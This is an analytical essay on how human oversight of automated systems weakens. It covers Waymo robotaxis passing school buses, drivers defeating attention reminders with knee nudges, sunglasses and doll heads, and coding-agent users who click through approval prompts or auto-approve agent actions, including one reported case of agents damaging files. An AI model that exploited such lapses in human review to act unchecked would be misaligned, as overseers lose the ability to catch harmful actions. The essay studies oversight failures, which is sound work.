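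Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), dates the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found that event through its own "field monitoring", and in October its engineers were analysing a rise in the rate of such events.

NHTSA started from a news story, the school district from camera footage and Waymo from monitoring its fleet. None of them publicly credits a passenger with helping to find the problem. Waymo may have received complaints from passengers that it didn't mention, and some of the cars may have been empty.

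A single recording of the Atlanta car, whoever filmed it, led to a federal investigation and to the review that uncovered the Austin cases. A report about a robotaxi can matter more than a report about a human driver because the same software runs in thousands of cars.

### Why bus drivers may not have reported them

There are simpler explanations for what happened in Austin than that its bus drivers had got used to robotaxis. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, and that vehicles of all kinds now pass them illegally a little over 7,000 times a year, an average of 13 or 14 times per bus. By mid-January 2026, about halfway through the school year, the district had counted 24 illegal passes by Waymo cars, or roughly one in every 150.

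Even if each of the 24 incidents involved a different bus, 495 of the 519 buses had none. A driver who did encounter one would have seen just one more car ignore the stop arm, while also needing to watch the children outside. No single driver could have seen the pattern until somebody pooled the footage from the whole fleet and looked for Waymo cars in it.

Drivers may also have had less reason to report anything because the cameras were already recording every pass for the police. A driver may have noticed a Waymo car and left the matter to the camera, or mentioned it to a supervisor who never told the district's police. Pickford's statement shows that reports did not reach the district, but not whether drivers saw the cars.

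Habituation to illegal passing in general, rather than to robotaxis, might have played some part. At 13 or 14 passes a year, an average driver would see one every two or three weeks of school, which is fairly infrequent compared with the warnings in the phone-app experiment. Drivers on busy roads would have seen many more.

People in Austin did notice robotaxi failures that got in their way. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting (Texas Tribune, 2026). A police officer moved the car within two minutes, and an onlooker's video of the incident spread widely. By then the city had logged 230 problems with self-driving cars since 2023, including blocked traffic and cars ignoring police officers. A car stuck across a road is easier to notice than one that passes a school bus, because it holds people up until someone deals with it, while the passing car is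 gone in seconds.

### The recall and the violations after it

Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of its driverless cars in mid-September. The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road.

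Waymo began installing a software fix on 5 November and finished on 17 November. It announced a recall in early December and filed it with NHTSA on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software, so it took no cars off the road. Waymo said that the failures had caused no collisions and that it knew of 12 related traffic citations, all for incidents between 25 September and 14 November.

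The district's count kept rising after the fix:

| When | Illegal passes by Waymo cars in Austin since August 2025 | Stage of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Late November 2025 | 19 | Just finished |
| December 2025 | 20 | Finished |
| Mid-January 2026 | 24 | Finished about two months earlier |
| Early March 2026 | 25 tickets issued | Finished more than three months earlier |

The first of these figures, the district's 19 documented incidents, appears in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from the regulator to Waymo. In it, Topka (2025) asks whether the company would stop driving at school times or issue a recall. Sources differ slightly on the January figure. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, gives 23 for Austin, along with nine in Atlanta since May 2025.

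Some of the evidence that the fix had failed was weaker than it looked. On 20 November, the district complained of five violations since 5 November, when Waymo had written to say that the updates were in place. But Waymo did not finish installing the software until 17 November, so some of those five cars may have been running the old version. The later cases are harder to explain this way, including one on 19 December in which, Blad reports, a Waymo car drove through an opposing lane while a child was preparing to cross to a waiting bus.

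The dates also give reason to question Waymo's diagnosis. Austin's count begins in August and Atlanta's in May, but the company dates the first case to 22 September. If any of the recorded passes happened before the August release, that release cannot have caused them, and correcting it might not prevent similar ones.

Pickford told the Tribune that Waymo must have known about the violations because it had paid each of the 25 tickets on time. The district asked the company to suspend service for about four hours each morning and afternoon while buses were running. Waymo disagreed with the district's view of the risk and declined. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

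In early December the district also lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two of its cars. According to School Transportation News, the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said "another two or three violations" followed. By then Waymo knew about the problem and had still not stopped it, so nobody needed to notice or report it. More attentive passengers or bus drivers could have revealed the first cases sooner, but they could not have fixed the software.

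### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a request for help, but a person gave it the wrong answer. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the incident. It was published by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but has no power to regulate. At about 7:55 a.m., the bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The Waymo, which had nobody in it, was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop.

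Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, an employee who helps the company's cars in unclear situations. Another car passed before the assistant replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and a car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers. There was no crash.

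The car was empty, so there was no passenger to notice the mistake. Robotaxis drive empty on their way to a customer, and during those trips informal oversight depends entirely on people outside the car. In this case, the bus's cameras recorded what happened.

The remote assistant provided formal oversight through a task much like answering an approval prompt. The assistant may have answered many such questions that day, few of them about a bus that was actually loading children. If so, the assistant may have been primed to answer "No", as people are when they search for something that rarely appears. Alternatively, the picture may have been poor, or the assistant may have seen other cars driving past and concluded that the signals were off. The NTSB's preliminary account does not identify a cause. To test for habituation, investigators would need the assistant's earlier answers, how long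 each one took and how often "No" had been correct.

This case is also a reason not to assume that appointed overseers do better than unpaid ones. Waymo had assigned a person to the job, and its car had sent that person the right question at the right moment. A driver supervising a partly automated car would at least have been looking at the bus through the windscreen.

### The investigations in late 2026

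On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall fixed the defect. The regulator found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA will use it to look for the causes of the incidents that followed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report.

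NHTSA says most of the Waymo school bus incidents it counted came after the software fix. This is hard to reconcile with the district's published figures, in which 19 of 25 violations had already happened by late November 2025. NHTSA must be counting a different set of incidents, perhaps including cases from other cities or from Waymo's own records. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA lists eight citations from Austin but treats the total, and the number Waymo supplied, as confidential. If many came from Waymo, the company has found failures through its own monitoring that the public still does not know about.

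Waymo told reporters that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation can lead to a citation only if a camera or witness catches it. The query does not establish that the fix failed. The NTSB's separate investigation was also still open, according to the November reports.

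### The missing earlier reporting rate

In Austin, the cameras recorded about 20 illegal passes over several months, but the school district received no reports of them from its drivers. This would be evidence of habituation only if drivers had reported such passes more often when robotaxis were new to the city. No figure from that earlier period has been published, and the drivers may never have reported these passes.

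The district has had the cameras since 2024, so for part of the comparison it could count each illegal pass by a robotaxi and check whether the bus driver reported it. If drivers had reported half of the first 20 passes and only one of the next 20, reporting would have declined, although drivers might have learned that the cameras made their reports unnecessary. The city's log of 230 problems could also help if it recorded who made each report.

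A separate test for passengers would require Waymo to identify the illegal passes that happened with someone aboard and compare how often first-time and regular riders reported them, preferably following the same riders over time. With so few known cases, this might take years. Atlanta's bus drivers may offer a quicker comparison. Their district has urged them to take extra care when a Waymo car is near a stop, and Austin's drivers may have had less reason to watch for the cars. If Atlanta's drivers report a larger share of the passes that cameras record than Austin's drivers did, the gap in Austin probably had more to do with what drivers thought their job was than with how used they were to seeing the cars.

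## Drivers who supervise partly automated cars

Unlike robotaxi passengers, drivers who use partial automation are responsible for watching the road, and there is better evidence on how their attention changes. In several studies, in-car cameras recorded the same drivers over their first month with a system. Many of them picked up their phones and let go of the wheel more often as the weeks went by, and in one study they also got better at satisfying the safeguard meant to stop them.

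### The driver's task and the reminders

Partial automation combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down for the car ahead, with lane centring, which steers. Engineers class it as Level 2 on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (fully self-driving). According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, the driver does the rest of the driving, including detecting hazards. More capable software has not changed this. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) notes that Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is still a Level 2 system and that the driver is responsible at all times.

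Partly automated cars monitor a driver's attention indirectly, through physical signs. Some measure turning force on the steering wheel, some detect the touch of a hand, and some use a camera to track the driver's head or eyes. When the expected sign is missing for too long, the car reminds the driver to pay attention.

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes how the reminders worked in a 2020 Tesla Model 3 running Autopilot, Tesla's older partial automation. A small icon of two grey hands on a wheel appeared on the central screen, with a flashing blue light and an instruction to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did nothing for about 15 seconds, the hands turned red and a tone sounded, then two tones. In the last stage, the tone became continuous, the car slowed down, and the driver lost automated steering for the rest of the trip (a lockout).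 Before then, the driver could stop the sequence just by nudging the wheel or flicking a scroll button on it.

### A month in a Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, ran the month-long studies with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) describes the first, in which 20 volunteers each had a car for a month. Ten drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control, and ten drove a Volvo S90 that also had Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation system. The researchers looked for drivers handling electronics or taking both hands off the wheel.

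At the start, drivers showed these signs of disengagement about as often with the automation on as with it off. IIHS first announced that Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely to show them after a month of using Pilot Assist. It then found mistakes in its coding of the Volvo footage, recoded all of it, and raised the figure to more than three times. The drivers were also 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as at the start. The revised paper left out the Range Rover drivers because the team had not validated the Range Rover data in the same way.

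These multiples come from ten people and may make the change sound larger than it was. The revised paper, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021), reports odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If "three times" is a ratio of odds, a driver who was disengaged 20% of the time at first would have ended up disengaged 43% of the time, about double.

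A later study, described in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), followed 29 drivers of 2017 Volvo S90s, also for four weeks each. The data took three years to collect, and during that time Volvo improved the lane centring and then the attention reminders. The 20 people who drove before the new reminders were more distracted while using Pilot Assist in the second fortnight than in the first. The nine who drove afterwards were about equally distracted in both fortnights, but the level was very high, at more than 30% of the time.

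Because the researchers had also changed whom they recruited, the results don't show whether the new reminders stopped attention from declining or made it worse from the beginning. Those nine people did a lot of motorway driving, and Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, suggest that spending a lot of time on roads where the system performs well may bring on distraction sooner. If so, these drivers may have changed within days, too fast for a comparison of fortnights to detect. They may also have been people who liked to use their phones at the wheel, but that can't fully explain the result, because they did it more with Pilot Assist than without.

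### What the Tesla drivers learned

Mueller and colleagues studied the reminders. Their 14 volunteers, who had never used partial automation, each got half an hour of instruction in a parked car and an hour of training on the road, then drove the Model 3 as their own car for a month. Together they covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 reminders, 98% of which stopped at the silent first stage.

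| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage reminder | 3.45 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| Time to put a hand back on the wheel | 2.77 seconds | 2.81 seconds |
| Reminders that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts among all 14 drivers | 9 | 1 |

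Drivers triggered more of Autopilot's first-stage reminders over time, and their behaviour around those reminders got worse. The safeguard would still appear to have worked very well if judged only by escalations and lockouts. From ten seconds before a reminder to ten seconds after it, drivers had both hands off the wheel for 33 percentage points more of the time in week 4 than in week 1, and spent 9 points more of the time on things unrelated to driving. They also took their hands off again about a second sooner once a reminder had stopped.

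Mueller and colleagues conclude that the drivers had learned roughly how long they could do something else before a reminder came on, and how little they had to do to stop it. Multiplying the reminder rates by the average lengths suggests that a reminder was on for about 16 minutes per 1,000 miles in week 1 and about 17 in week 4. The total time rose slightly even though the average reminder was shorter.

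The sensor measured turning force on the wheel, which has little to do with attention. In about half of the cases with usable footage, the reminder started while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough. In 126 cases, drivers stopped the reminder with a knee or another part of the body instead of their hands.

The evidence about where drivers looked is less clear. Around first-stage reminders, glances away from both the road and the car's screen rose by 9 percentage points, but glances at the screen fell by 8, so the share of time spent looking at the road probably changed very little. Attention to driving probably still fell, because looking at a screen that shows the car's speed is better than looking at a phone, but the evidence for this comes more from drivers' hands and activities than from their eyes. Darkness, sunglasses and other problems hid the driver's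 gaze in about a third of the first-stage cases.

These drivers put a hand back on the wheel as quickly in week 4 as in week 1, so they had not become habituated to the reminder. Habituation would have made them respond more slowly or not at all, as people did to the phone-app warnings. One plausible reason they kept responding is that ignoring the reminder led to noise and then to a lockout. They may have become habituated to the car's driving instead, but the study did not test for that.

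Whether the drivers were complacent depends on how often Autopilot made mistakes, which the study did not measure. Crash data from other cars do not show that the automation makes up for the lost attention. IIHS (2024) found little evidence in crash records and insurance claims that partial automation prevents crashes. The clearest results came from older BMW and Nissan models.

The Tesla sample was also small and uneven. Twelve of the 14 drivers were men, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. All 14 were new to both the car and Autopilot, so some of what they learned may have been about the car. Because the researchers examined behaviour only around reminders, their figures do not show how attentive the drivers were over whole trips.

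### A paid monitor in Tempe

Drivers who are paid to supervise a car can also stop paying attention. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and take over if the software failed. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The operator had been looking down at a phone and looked up too late.

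In its 2019 report on the crash, the NTSB described the operator's prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. It also blamed Uber for having no adequate means of dealing with complacency among its operators. The company could have checked on them using video from inside the cars but rarely did. It had also stopped assigning each car a second operator, who might have noticed the distraction.

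One crash is not enough to tell whether this operator had once been more careful. Reviewing footage of earlier shifts could have revealed this and alerted Uber before anyone died. Looking at a phone is a choice as well as a lapse, but the choice is easier in a car that nearly always drives itself without trouble.

Seven years later, a passenger in San Francisco filmed a Tesla ride-hailing operator, who was paid to supervise the car, asleep in the driver's seat and posted the video on Reddit, according to *Tesla safety driver falls asleep during passenger’s robotaxi ride* (Gitlin, 2025).

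### When drivers stay engaged

Reagan and colleagues found that when the Volvo drivers used adaptive cruise control alone, they were disengaged about as much as in manual driving, or less, as the month went on. These were the same people in the same cars, so simply getting used to a new car does not explain why they became less attentive with Pilot Assist. Drivers probably stayed attentive with cruise control because they still had to steer, and so had to keep looking at the road.

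The Volvo result is based on little driving, though. IIHS reported that only four of the ten Volvo drivers used cruise control alone once they knew both systems, and not often. The Range Rover drivers, who used cruise control a lot, looked at or picked up their phones more as they got used to it, although they did not text more. IIHS later set the Range Rover data aside, so they neither confirm nor refute the Volvo result.

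Some partly automated systems also let the driver share the steering. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stay on when the driver adjusts the car's position within the lane, while Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise stop steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey of 1,260 regular users of these systems, who watched a video, filmed from the driver's seat, of a car passing a pickup with a trailer that was touching the lane line. Owners whose systems allow shared steering were 40% less likely than the other owners to expect to stay hands-free, and 48% less likely when the trailer was weaving in and out of its lane.

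Each side of this comparison includes one hands-free system and one that requires hands on the wheel, so hands-free operation does not explain the result. Mueller, who led the study, suggests that people intervene less if they then have to keep switching the system back on. Most owners believed that their car allowed shared steering whether or not it did, so they do not seem to have reasoned this out. But the survey recorded what people said they would do, and Ford buyers may differ from Tesla buyers.

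New software can make drivers more careful again. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, interviewed 17 people who had used Full Self-Driving for between six months and five years. One software engineer said that after each update "you had to restart each trust again", and described relearning what the car could and could not do. This is a way of calibrating trust, since an update may have changed which situations the car handles badly. Another participant never fully trusted the car, and said it sometimes did something unexpected at intersections it had driven through a hundred times.

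Other participants had stopped paying attention, and one fell asleep on the motorway. A doctor said that on long drives "you could zone out", but also reported being more alert after the car made an unexpected manoeuvre. Similarly, programmers found more silent defects straight after a visible one. The interviews took place in 2024, and nobody measured how long drivers stayed more alert after a surprise.

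### Cameras and newer systems

The month-long studies used cars whose software is now old. The Volvos were 2017 models, and the Teslas ran versions from 2021 and 2022 that measured attention only by force on the steering wheel. Tesla now tracks the driver's eyes and head as well. A camera should make it harder to pass as attentive by nudging the wheel every few seconds, so the exact figures from those studies may not apply to current cars. But drivers could still learn how much inattention a camera-based system allows.

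IIHS surveyed about 600 regular users of three partly automated systems. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that 53% of Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users. At the time, Super Cruise used a camera to check whether drivers were looking at the road. The camera evidently did not keep them wary, though it may have kept their eyes on the road. Super Cruise is also hands-free, and its advertisements showed drivers clapping along to a song, so something other than the camera may have made its users comfortable.

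Ford's BlueCruise also has a driver-facing camera, but the camera did not prevent two fatal crashes in 2024. In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at nearly 75 mph hit a car that had stopped in the middle lane at night. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that the driver was looking for a charging station, and that investigators found no evidence that he or the car braked or swerved. Another driver had avoided the stopped car. In Philadelphia, the Ford's driver was drunk and using a phone, and two people died.

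In March 2026, the NTSB concluded that overreliance on automation contributed to both crashes and called for monitoring that detects distraction better. The drivers' glances away from the road had gone unnoticed, CNN (2026) reported. Because alcohol was involved, the Philadelphia crash is poor evidence about the effects of experience with automation. BlueCruise also allows shared steering, so the readiness to act that owners described in the survey did not protect everyone.

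Some drivers trick the camera that monitors them. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) describes Tesla owners who wear sunglasses or prop doll heads and photographs of themselves in front of the lens. NBC News had found 43 videos of owners asleep or otherwise distracted at the wheel, 17 of them posted in 2026. One owner who sleeps while the car drives said, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away." This owner seems to have based the decision on the car's record, but one person's record cannot show that sleeping is safe. The videos also do not show how common sleeping at the wheel is, because nobody knows how many drivers do it without being filmed.

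Most people may accept being watched. Nearly nine in ten owners of Subarus with a camera that detects distraction and drowsiness use it most or all of the time, according to IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025). This is encouraging for deployers worried that customers will switch such cameras off, but it does not show whether those drivers stay attentive.

Deployers also decide how much attention to require of drivers. NHTSA (2025) questioned Tesla about a feature that appeared to recommend Full Self-Driving to drowsy drivers. The regulator also cited public statements by Tesla and its representatives that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention" and that the software would nag drivers less. If Tesla relaxes the threshold for a reminder, drivers will get fewer reminders even if they behave as before, so the number of reminders cannot be used to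 measure their attention.

The Dutch vehicle regulator approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026, and five more EU countries accepted its certificate. Popa reports that drivers in Europe must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch it on. The quiz may correct misunderstandings about what the car can do, but drivers take it before they have got used to the car. The volunteers in the Tesla study had an hour and a half of training, and their behaviour still changed noticeably after the first week.

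Recent recordings show that drivers often step in without waiting for driver assistance to switch off. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips of drivers taking over from driver assistance on real roads, and reviewed 6,206 that did not involve a planned turn, lane change or stop. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. But every clip is centred on a takeover, so the collection leaves out failures that the driver never noticed. Wang and Zhou also do not report whether people became slower to step in as they gained experience.

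The danger can keep rising after a driver takes over. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of those, the car came closer to a collision, measured in seconds until impact, in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the takeover. At 75 mph, the speed of the San Antonio crash, a car travels about 40 metres in that time, so a driver who looks up late may still hit a hazard after noticing it.

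## Approval prompts in coding agents

Users of coding agents are sometimes prompted to approve or refuse an action hundreds of times in a session, and they approve nearly every request. In one large experiment, only about one in seven people refused a clearly dangerous command that appeared among routine ones. People who had already answered 50 or more prompts were even less likely to refuse it. Many experienced users turn the prompts off, but experienced users also interrupt the agent more often than new users do. It is unclear how much these interruptions make up for the lost checks.

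### What a prompt asks and how users remove it

Given a request such as "fix the login page", a coding agent reads the project's files, then repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out and looks at the result. It may edit a file, install a package or send data over the internet. Most of the evidence concerns Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In its Manual mode, the agent asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing most of these prompts with an automated check.

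Approval prompts often give users little information about what they are approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares current designs and finds that most prompts show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The request looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file, so a user can read the whole prompt and still miss the danger.

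Users can get rid of prompts with allow-rules or auto-approve. An allow-rule tells the agent to stop asking about a certain kind of command. The security company UpGuard's *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026) and related research describe how broad these rules can become. A rule for one exact command would save little clicking, so Claude Code may propose one that covers any Python script, UpGuard found. A user who accepts it because of one harmless script has also approved every later script, including ones the agent has yet to write. Auto-approve removes all the prompts at once.

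Users commonly write rules that allow commands without a prompt, or bypass the prompts altogether. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and that the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Many of those rules effectively allowed any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

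Other companies have found that some developers give coding agents broad permissions. OpenAI found that a "sizable minority" of internal users of its coding agent, Codex, allowed every command beginning with "python". UpGuard examined 18,470 Claude configuration files from public code repositories and concluded that one in five developers let agents take high-risk actions without oversight. Developers don't usually publish these files, though, so the ones who did may be less careful than most.

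Removing prompts sometimes leads to problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of file problems involving agents and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had auto-approved the action, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Because the analysis covers only reported problems, it can't show how often auto-approve causes damage. It does suggest that people choose auto-approve because they could otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session.

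### What approval rates can and cannot show

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approve 93% of prompts. By August the company's figure was 97%, and Anthropic argued that a rate this high suggests many users click through by reflex.

But careful users would also have a high approval rate if nearly all requests were harmless. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and that users refuse 3% of the others because they want something done differently. A user who catches every dangerous command would approve 96.9% of all prompts, compared with 97.0% for a user who catches none, so the approval rate would be a poor measure of how well users catch dangerous commands.

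The rise from 93% to 97% is hard to interpret for the same reason. Allow-rules should have pushed the rate down, because they remove the routine requests and leave the unusual ones. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have made fewer bad requests, or the two figures may count different things.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which Anthropic cites as evidence that people scrutinise plans more than prompts. They probably do, but a plan also contains more to disagree with. It describes a whole approach in ordinary language, and a user may reject it just to ask for changes. Once the user has accepted a plan, most of the commands that follow from it should be acceptable too. Some gap between the 39% rejection rate for plans and the 3% rate for prompts would therefore appear even if people read both with equal care.

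Users differ in how carefully they say they read approval prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Among the 107 who answered the questions about prompts, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests kept looking alike.

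About three-quarters of these practitioners also reported checking requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than other requests. If people did behave this way, even someone who approves routine commands with little scrutiny should notice a dangerous one.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested this by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The swap changed only what the tester saw, so approving the prompt never ran the dangerous command.

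Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is the most direct measurement available of oversight declining within a session. Every tester faced exactly one planted failure, so refusals cannot have fallen because the agent became safer. The result also doesn't depend on testers' opinions of their own attention. Refusals fell within one sitting, rather than over three weeks as in the phone-app experiment.

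Yet even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command, and that share rose by only 12 percentage points later. They may have stopped paying attention to such dialogs long before the study, or some may have read the command and not understood it. It is also unclear how much they knew about programming, since the article's text calls them testers, while the chart caption that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog calls them developers.

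### How far to trust the decline

Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. That would matter little if the timing of the command was random, but Anthropic does not say whether it was. If the timing depended on how the session went, the late group may have consisted largely of people who click quickly, since they get through more prompts.

Suppose careful readers refuse half of the dangerous commands, quick clickers refuse 3%, and nobody's behavior changes during the session. If careful readers made up 30% of the early group and 4% of the late one, the refusal rates would be about 17% and 5%. Such a large shift in the mix of users seems unlikely, but a smaller shift could account for part of the decline.

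Anthropic gives the two percentages but not the number of people behind each, and the size of the late group also affects whether the fall from 17% could be chance. If 100 testers saw the command after 50 or more prompts and five refused, the true rate is probably below about 11%, and the fall is hard to attribute to chance. If only 40 testers saw it and two refused, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 17%.

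The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had no files to lose, and approving everything may have been the quickest way to finish a paid job. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The 13.6% may therefore understate how often people refuse dangerous commands in real work, although the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Low stakes explain the decline less well, because the stakes were just as low at the start of the session.

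If the decline is real, it could reflect habituation, tiredness or a reasonable inference, after 50 harmless requests, that the next one is probably harmless too. Anthropic reports no test, such as redesigning the prompt partway through, that would distinguish between these explanations.

Anthropic published the experiment to justify replacing prompts with its automated check, so it benefited from human reviewers scoring poorly. This is a good reason to want the full data, but it doesn't justify dismissing the result. In March, Anthropic had conceded that the check was "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully. The experiment shows how the average tester behaved, and some users will do much better.

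### People who catch more

Two other sources found much higher refusal rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The 34 participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task.

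The participants' job was easier because they had only 18 actions to judge, seven of them out of bounds, and each came with a plain description of what it would do. They spent less than two and a half minutes on the decisions. Of the 34 "misses", 30 were debatable because participants had let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would welcome.

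Yan also had another group set four rules in advance, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. This group blocked fewer of the out-of-bounds actions, and most of the unblocked ones went ahead because a participant approved them at the time. Fewer prompts evidently don't guarantee more careful answers, at least in a session this short.

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, describes an online game in which players caught about two-thirds of the threats over 40,000 plays. It acknowledges that several prompts were ambiguous without more context. Because players of such a game know that threats are coming, their score is better evidence of whether people can recognise a dangerous command than of whether they will look for one during ordinary work.

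Together, these results suggest that the testers failed more because they did not look than because they could not judge, though the tasks differ too much for a firm comparison.

### Why experienced users interrupt more often

Besides answering approval prompts, users can supervise an agent by watching it work and interrupting it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) compares Claude Code users by how many sessions they have completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

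The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from other users from the start.

Anthropic thinks users change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs correcting, which the company takes as a sign of active monitoring.

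Greater use of auto-approve could explain the whole increase in interruptions without anyone becoming more watchful. Suppose users at every level of experience interrupt 21% of turns when auto-approve is on and 1% when it is off. The overall rate would be 5% if auto-approve were on for 20% of turns and 9% if it were on for 40%. In this invented example, users object by interrupting because they no longer have prompts to refuse. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway.

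The less reassuring reading is that users mostly interrupt when trouble is visible. They stop the agent when they notice it is stuck or see an error message, but a silent failure gives them no such cue. Anthropic's breakdown of why people interrupt is consistent with both readings. In 32% of cases, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, which suggests that they were following the work to some extent. In 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. In another 19%, users had enough help already, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Claude sorted the interruptions into these categories. Anthropic does not break them down by user experience, so the figures don't show which kind grew with experience.

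The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users interrupt fewer than 10% of turns. This alone doesn't show neglect, because the median turn lasts about 45 seconds and most may need no correction. Intervening less can also be a reasonable response to a better agent. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

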